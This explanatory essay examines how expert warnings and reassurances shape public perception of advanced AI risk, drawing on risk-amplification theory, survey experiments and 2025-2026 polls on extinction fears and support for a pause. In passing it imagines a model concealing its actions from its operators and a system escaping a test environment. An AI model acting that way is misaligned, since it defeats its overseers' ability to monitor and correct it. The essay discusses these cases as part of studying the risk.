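# How expert statements shape public perception of advanced AI risk

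## How do people judge a risk they cannot see for themselves?

Public perception of AI risk is how likely ordinary people think artificial intelligence is to cause harm, and how bad they think the harm would be. Social scientists call such a judgement a risk perception, whether or not it matches the actual danger. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, and the more capable ones that companies are trying to build. Some researchers and company leaders believe these systems pose an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Others in the field think the idea is far-fetched.

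Almost nobody outside the AI field can check claims about the risk from advanced AI. A householder can look at a river and form some view of the flood risk, but the public has nothing comparable to look at when a model is still in training. People therefore rely on expert statements, which are public claims about AI risk by someone presented as knowing the field, whether a researcher, a company leader or a specialist commentator. A warning is an expert statement that the danger is serious or near, and a reassurance is one that the danger is small, distant or under control.

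Most of the ideas researchers use to study expert statements about AI risk come from work in the 1980s and 1990s on nuclear power, chemicals and contaminated food, and they fit AI imperfectly.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Risk analysts traditionally multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths counts the same as one certain death. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) observed that most people also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could turn into a catastrophe. Americans at the time took little interest in indoor radon, smoking or driving without a seat belt, although all three were well-documented hazards. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant released so little radiation that probably nobody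 will die of it, yet it devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation of the whole nuclear industry and more public opposition to it.

The psychologist Paul Slovic set out the psychometric approach to studying how people judge risk in *Perception of risk* (1987). Researchers ask people to rate a long list of hazards on numerical scales, such as how controllable, deadly, new and well understood by science each one is. Some of these scales rise and fall together, and much of the variation reduces to two dimensions. Dread combines lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. Unfamiliarity combines newness, invisibility, delayed effects and poor scientific understanding. Together they predict how much lay people worry about a hazard better than its death count does, and dread is the stronger predictor. Dread is also separate from perceived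 probability. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread intensely but think fairly unlikely.

AI has no single place on these scales because the term covers too many things. A film recommendation scores low on dread. A system that acts against its operators' wishes and that they cannot stop has nearly every feature associated with high dread, because the risk is involuntary, uncontrollable and possibly fatal to everyone. Unfamiliarity is harder to judge. Many people now use a chatbot at work, so the product is familiar, but the ways it might do serious harm are invisible, mostly in the future, and disputed by specialists. Based on the definitions rather than on measurement, the extreme scenarios belong somewhere near nuclear accidents on both dimensions, and everyday uses do not.

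For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from 71 that ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgments. The two groups roughly agreed about AI that makes medical diagnoses and about criminal use of AI, but differed widely on AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions. Slovic's work would lead us to expect this kind of gap, but the survey had no separate scales for dread or unfamiliarity, so it cannot show that these cause it. The gap may also exist because people who already think AI is beneficial are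 more likely to make a career of it.

If unfamiliarity makes a risk seem greater, knowledge should calm people down, but the findings conflict. Brauner and colleagues cite Novozhilova and colleagues (2024), who found that people more familiar with AI trust it more, and Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. Perhaps learning about a technology makes it less strange to people but also gives them more specific things to worry about. Either way, public concern about AI can't be treated as a shortage of information that experts could fill.

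### From a statement to a public reaction

The psychometric approach describes how individuals perceive risk. Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain how people influence each other's perceptions, and in particular why a risk that specialists consider minor sometimes causes a large public reaction. They called this process the social amplification of risk, borrowing from communications engineering the idea that every relay can strengthen, weaken or alter the signal it passes on.

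Suppose a researcher at an AI company publishes a test in which a model concealed its actions from the people operating it. She has already filtered what the public can learn by choosing which results to write up. Kasperson and colleagues describe a real case of filtering at this early stage. In 1984, when the public was alarmed about food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a fumigant called ethylene dibromide. It concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was another significant source. Politicians, journalists and the public heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air.

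Journalists, campaign groups, public agencies, opinion leaders and friends then pass the claim on. Kasperson and colleagues call each of them, and the scientist too, an amplification station. Heavy coverage can raise concern whether or not it is accurate. Open dispute among experts also tends to raise concern when people already fear the risk, because it makes them doubt that anyone understands it. Dramatic detail makes the danger easier to picture. Words also bring associations, as "dump" does for a waste site and "killer robot" would for the AI test.

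In an experiment by Jagiello and Hills (2018), people passed balanced information about a risk along a chain, each writing a message for the next. The messages grew more negative along the chain, most of all for topics people dread. Showing people the original balanced text again did not reverse this. If people dread extreme AI scenarios as much as they appear to, a careful, hedged expert statement could reach most of its audience in a much more alarming form, even if everyone passes it on in good faith.

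People then interpret what has reached them using rules of thumb, their values and conversations with their own circle. Their response depends heavily on what Kasperson and colleagues call signal value, which is what an event suggests about dangers still to come. A small accident in a poorly understood system can cause great public disturbance because it suggests that nobody is in control, while a train wreck that kills many people may cause little because everyone understands trains. Signal value can also be high when an official resigns on grounds of conscience, since people may conclude that the managers are hiding something. Even a reassurance can, in principle, alarm its audience. When regulators describe a contaminant as a very low risk compared with others, people may conclude that the regulators do not care who gets hurt. Kasperson and colleagues offered these ideas as hypotheses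 and did not test them.

The final effects are on policy and markets: demands for regulation, lost sales, higher insurance costs, and suspicion of related technologies. These can set off another round of reactions. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than 25%. An AI company might likewise lose business after a competitor has a serious accident. The chain can also make a well-documented danger seem smaller as news of it passes from station to station. Kasperson and colleagues call this attenuation and give radon as an example.

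For AI, the chain seems to have started more often with statements than with accidents. Neri and Cozman, in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), applied the framework to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They found that users linked AI risk mostly with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attributed it to experts taking public positions, since no disaster had occurred that could explain it. Twitter users don't represent the whole public, and the data end four years before the release of ChatGPT, but the finding is still a good reason to study what experts say.

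AI exposes a weakness in the framework. Its authors called it "fledgling" and did not claim that it could predict which risks would be amplified. They also denied that there is a "true" risk for the public to distort. Yet the puzzle they set out to solve arises only where specialists have an agreed estimate to compare with the public reaction. Epidemiologists can supply one for radon, but AI researchers cannot for loss of control over advanced AI, so nobody can say with confidence whether a given public reaction amplifies or attenuates the danger. The framework is still useful for describing how information about a risk reaches the public.

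### Framing, agenda-setting and elite cues

Three effects of public statements are easy to confuse, because one statement can have all of them at once.

Framing means presenting a subject so that one aspect of it stands out. A journalist can write about a new model as a threat to office jobs, as a step towards human extinction or as a tool for criminals, and readers of the three articles will weigh different things when they judge it. The frame need not make anyone more or less worried overall. Which frame people meet can matter a lot, since researchers at the University of Zurich found that most people take AI's immediate risks more seriously than the theoretical prospect of its threatening humanity. An episodic frame presents one person's story, such as that of a translator who lost her clients, while a thematic frame describes the trend. Jay Hmielowski and colleagues at the University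 of Florida (2022) examined how these two frames for AI's economic threat affect whether people share the news online. In their model, the frame changes how close the threat feels, which changes the perceived risk, which changes sharing.

Agenda-setting concerns which subjects people think about. If every news programme leads on AI for a month, more people will name it when asked about the country's biggest problems, even if their opinion of it has not changed. The effect is on salience, or how much a subject is on people's minds, rather than on how worried they say they are. Attention is limited, and Kasperson and colleagues note that repeated stories about one risk draw it away from others.

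An elite cue is a position taken by a trusted leader or group, which people adopt without working through the subject. For example, a voter who has never thought about AI regulation hears that her party's leader opposes it, and then opposes it too. She isn't relying on the leader's argument, and may not have heard it. A cue works only if people know whose position it is, whereas the content of a warning can persuade them even if a stranger delivers it. In practice, the two kinds of influence are hard to tell apart. Kasperson and colleagues remark that a prestigious source can make up for a message with little in it, at least in the short run, and that a group of Nobel laureates will command attention that a press release from the nuclear industry will not.

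An open letter in which famous scientists compare AI to nuclear war would frame AI as a matter of survival, increase news coverage of it, and give the scientists' admirers a cue about what to think. If concern rose the following week, a poll could not show which of these was responsible. The cause matters because a rival cue from an equally trusted figure might cancel the first cue's effect, while an agenda-setting effect, which comes from the news coverage, would probably fade as the news moved on.

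### Why trust is easier to lose

All of this depends on whether people believe the speaker. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that conflicts over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy, not a result of public ignorance or irrationality. He thought they were made worse by technological and social changes that steadily destroy trust. Part of the problem is that bad news about an institution lowers trust in it more than good news raises it.

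Trust might be easier to lose than to gain because an accident is an event that makes a story, while a year without one is not. An AI company could run a model for a year without serious harm and gain very little trust, then lose much of what it had when one system got out of a test environment. Fear may be similarly hard to reverse. Kasperson and colleagues quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

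The asymmetry has limits. In *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), Cvetkovich and colleagues ran two surveys on trust in the nuclear power industry and in the food supply. They found that it mattered whether the news was good or bad, but also how much people had trusted the managers beforehand. People who already trust an institution tend to interpret news in its favour, and those who distrust it do the opposite. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), a review mainly of American and British surveys, Dreksler, Law and colleagues found that existing trust in technology companies to govern AI well is low to middling, and that trust in governments is often not much higher.

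### Believing, worrying, noticing and wanting action

"The public is concerned about AI" can mean at least four things: people may believe that a risk exists, feel worried by it, think about it without being prompted, or want someone to act on it. Dreksler and colleagues draw a similar line between what people think, how they feel and how they act, and warn that none of these translates directly into the next. They also looked at a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies and found that the vast majority measured what people think, so much less is known about how they feel and act.

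*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures perceived risk separately from support for slowing AI development and support for banning advanced AI, then tests how well perceived risk predicts each. Its measure of perceived risk is the average of respondents' ratings, from 1 to 7, of four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States, and future generations. This average can hide disagreement about extinction, the claim that dominates the expert debate. Someone who rates the extinction statement 2 and the other three 6 gets a score of 5, the same as someone who rates all four 5.

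A made-up respondent shows how far the four can diverge. Say that she is 58 and drives a school bus.

| What the pollster wants to know | Question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Could AI cause a catastrophe for humanity? (1 to 7) | 6 |
| Worry | How worried are you about this? | Somewhat |
| Salience | What are the most important problems facing the country? | Prices, then health care. She does not mention AI. |
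| Wanting action | Should the government require safety tests for powerful AI? | Yes, but it would not change her vote. |

A pollster who asked her only about belief would count her as alarmed, while one who asked only the open question about the country's problems would conclude that AI doesn't matter to her. Both would have recorded her answers correctly. It is also hard to measure how a warning affects her, because she already scores 6 out of 7 on belief. A warning could make her think about AI every day and barely raise that score. A reassurance might leave her belief unchanged but take away what little attention she pays to the subject.

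### What a survey experiment can and cannot show

Polls can track all four outcomes over time, but they are poor at showing what changed them. Suppose a poll finds that people who have heard expert warnings about AI are more worried than people who have not. Three explanations fit this result equally well: the warnings worried them, worried people look for warnings, or people who follow the news closely both hear more warnings and worry more about everything.

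Comparing the same people's answers before and after they hear a message gives limited evidence of its effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. Afterwards, their average estimate of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe was 6 percentage points higher. Of the 89, 54 gave the same estimate as before, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The shifts were larger among people who had known little about the subject, which fits the idea that people rely on experts most where they know least. But the evidence is only suggestive, because everyone had chosen to attend, they may have guessed what the organisers hoped to see, and there was no similar group that stayed away or heard a talk on another subject.

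A survey experiment provides a comparison group. Researchers recruit a sample, and a computer randomly assigns each person to read one of two texts, such as a warning from an AI scientist or a neutral article of the same length. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. A difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the text.

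In an invented example, 2,000 people take part, 1,000 in each group, and 46% of those who read the warning say they are very worried, compared with 40% of the others. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points. Its standard error, the usual measure of how much such a difference varies by chance, is the square root of (0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 1,000) + (0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly two standard errors either side, runs from just under 2 points to a little over 10. So the warning probably raised worry, but the increase could be small or large. With only 200 people, the same 6-point difference could easily have been due to chance.

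The design also lets researchers separate a frame from a cue. They can give two groups the same warning and change only the name at the top, or keep the name and change the danger the warning describes.

Experiments on expert statements measure the effect of reading one text, once, among people paid to read it. In ordinary life, people skip such texts or encounter them many times over several years, usually alongside opposing views. Researchers mostly measure the effect within minutes, so they cannot tell whether it lasts. Participants often come from paid online survey panels and may be more at ease with technology than the general public. Requiring people to read an article probably exaggerates its effect, but testing a single exposure may understate the effect of years of repetition. If most people in the comparison group have already heard scientists warn about AI, the experiment measures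 only the effect of one more warning.

Salience is particularly hard to study in a survey experiment, because respondents who have just read about AI and are answering questions about it are already thinking about AI, whichever text they received. To find out whether a warning made them think about it, researchers would have to ask a more general question days later, such as what the country's most important problems are, without mentioning AI first.

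## How worried is the public about advanced AI?

In June 2026, 52% of American adults said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In 2021, when the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, first asked the question, 37% said so. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned than excited in each year:

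| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the following summer. Overall concern has barely changed since. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30, but a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64 roughly offset that rise.

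Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points. In 2021 the question began with a sentence explaining what AI programs do. Pew later dropped that sentence, which probably made little difference, since 37% of adults were more concerned than excited before the change and 38% were after it.

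Pew's question about AI in daily life is a weak measure of worry about advanced AI. "Daily life" brings to mind chatbots and automated phone lines, so someone who fears extinction can give the same answer as someone who dislikes automated customer service. Pew also asks people to weigh concern against excitement, which hides how strong either feeling is. Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults about each feeling separately in March 2026. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents were both.

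### Polls on human survival

At least five polls between October 2025 and October 2026 asked Americans directly about human survival. Yahoo and the polling company YouGov ran the first. The online magazine The Argument ran the second, a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The other three came within about a month of each other, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Politico polled 2,064 adults, and The Express Tribune covered the results in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll published its results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults, and ABC News reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

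| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | It is likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | It is likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
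| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |

Sampling error explains almost none of the spread, because the Politico and ABC polls each have a margin of error of about 2 points. Opinion is also unlikely to have fallen by 40 points in the roughly two weeks between Quinnipiac's poll and ABC's.

Much of the difference comes from how much risk respondents had to see to be counted. In Politico's poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru, a Russian news site, reports that another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. The 63% in the table includes everyone from "moderate" upwards. "Moderate" was the most popular answer, perhaps because it is in the middle of the scale and suits people with no firm view. It would also have attracted anyone who thought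 the risk was small but not *very* small. ABC's 33% leaves out everyone who saw some risk but wouldn't call it high.

The three autumn polls differ by 5 points if we count only the strongest answers, compared with 40 points if we also count the weaker ones. In Politico's poll, 37% said the destruction of humanity was almost certain or a significant risk, 38% told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, and 33% told ABC the risk was high.

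The polls also measure different things. Quinnipiac asked respondents how concerned they were that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", while Yahoo and YouGov asked whether the outcome was likely. People can be very concerned about something they think improbable, such as nuclear war.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* quotes Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, who said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade. A respondent who agreed with him and put the chance at 12% would probably tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell Politico that the risk is significant. If YouGov asked her whether AI was likely to destroy humanity, she would have to say no. ABC's question would be the hardest for her, because 12% is low for a forecast but extremely high for human extinction.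 With the same opinion throughout, she would count as alarmed in two of these polls, as unworried in a third, and as either in the fourth.

ABC's respondents also rated extinction alongside hacking, job losses and other harms that they may have found easier to picture. The comparison could have made extinction seem less likely than it would have in a separate question. This is a guess, because ABC did not ask half of its sample about extinction alone for comparison.

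In the two polls about likelihood, YouGov got 53% in October 2025 and The Argument got 27% some seven months later. Differences in scale cannot account for the gap, and neither can a steady growth in fear, since the later figure is lower. The sample and wording may have contributed. One poll sampled registered voters, and "destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", since someone could use it to mean ruining society or making people less human. To find out how much the phrase matters, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

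The full results from Quinnipiac and Politico suggest that a little over a third of Americans strongly fear for human survival and another quarter to a third have a milder fear. Between a fifth and a quarter see little or nothing to fear.

### Support for standards, slowing down and pausing

Americans agree much more about safety rules. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, while 9% oppose it. It also found that 91% think it is very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. More people support standards than are even somewhat concerned about human survival, so some supporters must be thinking of other harms or believe that any powerful product should meet a safety standard.

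In two polls, most respondents chose careful AI development over staying ahead of other countries, which is a harder test of support for safety than asking about safety standards alone. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar split in a Fox News poll of registered voters. About 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither pollster specified how far the United States might fall behind, and respondents who expected it to lose its lead altogether might answer differently.

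Campaign groups, which have an interest in high figures, report levels of support for safety rules similar to those in other polls. Demand Progress (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them, and 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. This is 10 points below Quinnipiac's result, but proving safety is a stricter requirement than meeting a standard.

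Most pollsters also find a majority who think AI is moving too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports October results from the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago: 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey that asked 5,119 adults a similar question but added a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. The share who said "too quickly" was 63%, almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, while 19% said about right and 2% too slow. Uncertain people seem to choose "about right" when a pollster doesn't offer "not sure", though the two surveys were eight months apart.

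Other pollsters got quite different figures for the share of people who think AI development is moving too fast. An Economist/YouGov poll put it at 71%, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. Politico's April 2026 poll found only 44%, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), though that was still the most popular answer.

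Support for a pause depends more on the wording. In Politico's September poll, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 22% didn't know. The first option combines two opinions, and a person can hold one without the other. A cancer patient might think AI is far from good enough but still want a pause because it frightens her, so neither answer would fit her.

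A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found more support for a pause than Politico did. Just under two-thirds of the 2,000 adults it polled backed an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. The institute specified the pause's purpose and when it would end, while Politico presented the case for continuing alongside the case for stopping. Either of these differences, or a difference in the samples, could explain the gap of about 15 points.

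Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development instead of two. Of those polled, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% wanted to slow down, and the remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from the network's September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The two results are compatible, because many people who would otherwise back a pause probably choose a slowdown when it is offered. Reuters and Ipsos asked only about slowing down, which 55% called a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. A politician could therefore be fairly confident of public support for a promise to slow AI down, but not for a promise to halt it.

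AI divides the parties less than most American political questions do. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, commenting on a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, called the relative lack of partisan polarisation on AI "particularly striking". Democrats are still more worried than Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and ABC found that 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, against 24% of Republicans. Majorities of both parties, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, think the federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. *Most Americans say* carries the full text of ABC's report.

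### Where extinction ranks

ABC's poll allows a direct comparison with other worries, because respondents rated all of them on the same scale.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Increasing economic inequality | 54% |
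| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction comes last by a wide margin, but respondents were probably ranking these outcomes by likelihood. Someone who thinks job losses are more likely than extinction may still consider extinction more serious. It would be more surprising if a third of the country thought the risk of human extinction was high but did not consider it important.

The Argument's poll found something similar. Only 6% of respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, although 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely. Jain calculates that 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves only about 2% who did both, so most of the voters who named AI did so for other reasons. The bus driver invented earlier, who rated a catastrophe 6 out of 7 and then talked about prices, is fairly typical. The poll predates the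 incidents and warnings of the summer and autumn, so AI may matter more to voters now.

The mismatch has several possible explanations. People may doubt that their vote affects what AI companies do, or expect the danger to arrive long after the next election. Some may pick "likely" because the question made them think about a frightening idea that they didn't believe before the poll. The poll data don't show which explanation is right, but the last would most weaken the 27% as evidence of public alarm.

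Jobs are a more familiar worry. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expect it to lead to more. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was people losing their jobs, including his own. He could picture driverless trucks running on the interstate all day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, but said he did not know how that kind of future would turn out and could do nothing to control it.

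### Satisfied users and optimistic experts

In both polls, people are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. ABC found that 50% of Americans think AI is good for them personally, while 42% think it is good for society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expect a negative effect on themselves.

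Chatbot use has also grown while concern has stayed high. About half of American adults (49%) use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew worded the earlier question differently. In the 2026 survey, 30% of all adults, or about three in five chatbot users, said chatbots help their productivity, while 5% of all adults said chatbots hurt it. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of Americans said products using AI made them nervous and the same share expected to use AI tools more in the future.

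Views of AI in science are similarly mixed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. But 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so many people expected both.

Wording affects the positive answers even more than the negative ones. In September, 39% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while about half were unsure or gave no answer. Three weeks later an ABC poll, also conducted by Ipsos, found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% good, leaving almost nobody undecided. The negative share was 18 points higher than in the Reuters poll and the positive share 31 points higher. If the two samples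 were similar, most undecided people chose the positive answer once they had to pick one. A critic of AI could cite the Reuters poll to show that opponents outnumber supporters by more than three to one, while an AI company could cite the ABC poll to show that the country is fairly evenly divided.

Experts are far more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on work. In a comparison that Pew published in 2025, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Brauner and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked both groups to rate short scenarios. The gap in Pew's results may partly reflect different interpretations of the question. A researcher asked about "how people do their jobs" might imagine a colleague finishing a task faster, while a truck driver might imagine losing their job. Satisfaction with chatbots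 at work also doesn't seem to make people hopeful about work in general. In ABC's poll, 20% saw a big chance of AI making people more productive, while 38% saw little or no chance.

Someone who builds AI systems can expect them to improve office work over the next few years and still think a much more capable system might kill everyone. The gap between experts and the public on jobs is therefore not evidence that experts are unworried about extinction.

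### Outside the United States

Americans may be more worried about AI than most people. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about it. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) compares the American results with those from 24 other countries and reports that concern was lower in many of them. Most of the surveys on expert statements and AI risk are American, so their findings may not hold in places where people start out less concerned.

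Politico's September poll covered 12,407 adults in six countries. 72news.ru reports that 50.8% of respondents in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany see risks from uncontrolled AI development. These are almost certainly the shares who want a pause, because the American figure matches the 48% who chose that option and is well below the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. If so, support for a pause varies by less than 6 points across the five countries, with the United States near the middle of the range. The site describes Spain as the least worried of the six, but its only figure for Spain, 39.8%, is the share who want development to continue. The comparable American figure is 31%.

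All six are wealthy Western countries, where people see much of the same news about the same few American companies. Pew's research covers a wider range of countries, so it is a better guide to how unusual American attitudes are, but Pew asked about AI in daily life, not human survival.

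## What have experts told the public about AI risk?

The Straits Times reported that 69% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September 2026 said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The best known of those calls had come eight days earlier. Prominent people had been warning the public about AI for twelve years by then, but the most famous early warnings came from people outside the field and gave no date for the danger.

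### Warnings without a date, 2014 to 2016

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was "summoning the demon". That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In Neri and Cozman's data, the link between AI and existential risk became popular on Twitter just after the fourth quarter of 2014.

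Neither Hawking nor Musk worked on AI. Hawking had no commercial stake in it, while Musk had invested in the AI company DeepMind and would help found OpenAI in 2015. Some AI researchers shared their concern, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who had written a newspaper article with Hawking earlier in 2014. The three made a modest request in January 2015, when they signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund that research.

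The best-known reassurance of the period came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, a Chinese search company that was building its own AI systems. In March 2015 he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that killer robots might exist in the far future, but he thought it was too early to work on preventing them. Mars might also be overcrowded one day, but nobody has landed there, so anyone who tried to solve the problem now wouldn't know where to begin.

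A panel of researchers convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) was also careful about timing. Its 2016 report on life in 2030 found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel reasoned that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future. The word "imminent" limits the finding to the years just ahead, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI would never be dangerous.

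### Two statements in 2023

After ChatGPT's release, many more AI researchers joined the argument. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a co-winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on the methods behind modern AI. Musk also signed, the same month he founded his own AI company, xAI.

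Yann LeCun, who had shared the award with Bengio and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, said he disagreed with the letter's premise. He later told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". Ng joined him in an online discussion to argue against the pause. Other critics did warn the public about AI, but thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the risks of language models, replied that AI's harms were "real and present" and came from the companies deploying it. They wanted rules making companies disclose how they built their systems and what data they used.

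The second statement, published in May, was one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* said that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of that Turing Award, who had just left Google to speak freely. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, although their companies were building the technology.

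The Center for AI Safety said it kept the statement short because people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The short text was also easier to agree on, because it left signatories free to decide what a global priority required. The pause letter's proposal, by contrast, would have stopped Altman's next model. The one-sentence statement gave the public strong evidence that leading figures took the risk of extinction seriously, but it didn't show that they agreed on what to do.

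### Calls for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied AI risk for two decades and relies on donors who share its concern. They argue that developers can't choose or inspect the goals that modern AI systems acquire in training, and that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, would have no reason to keep us alive if its goals differed even slightly from ours. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building one.

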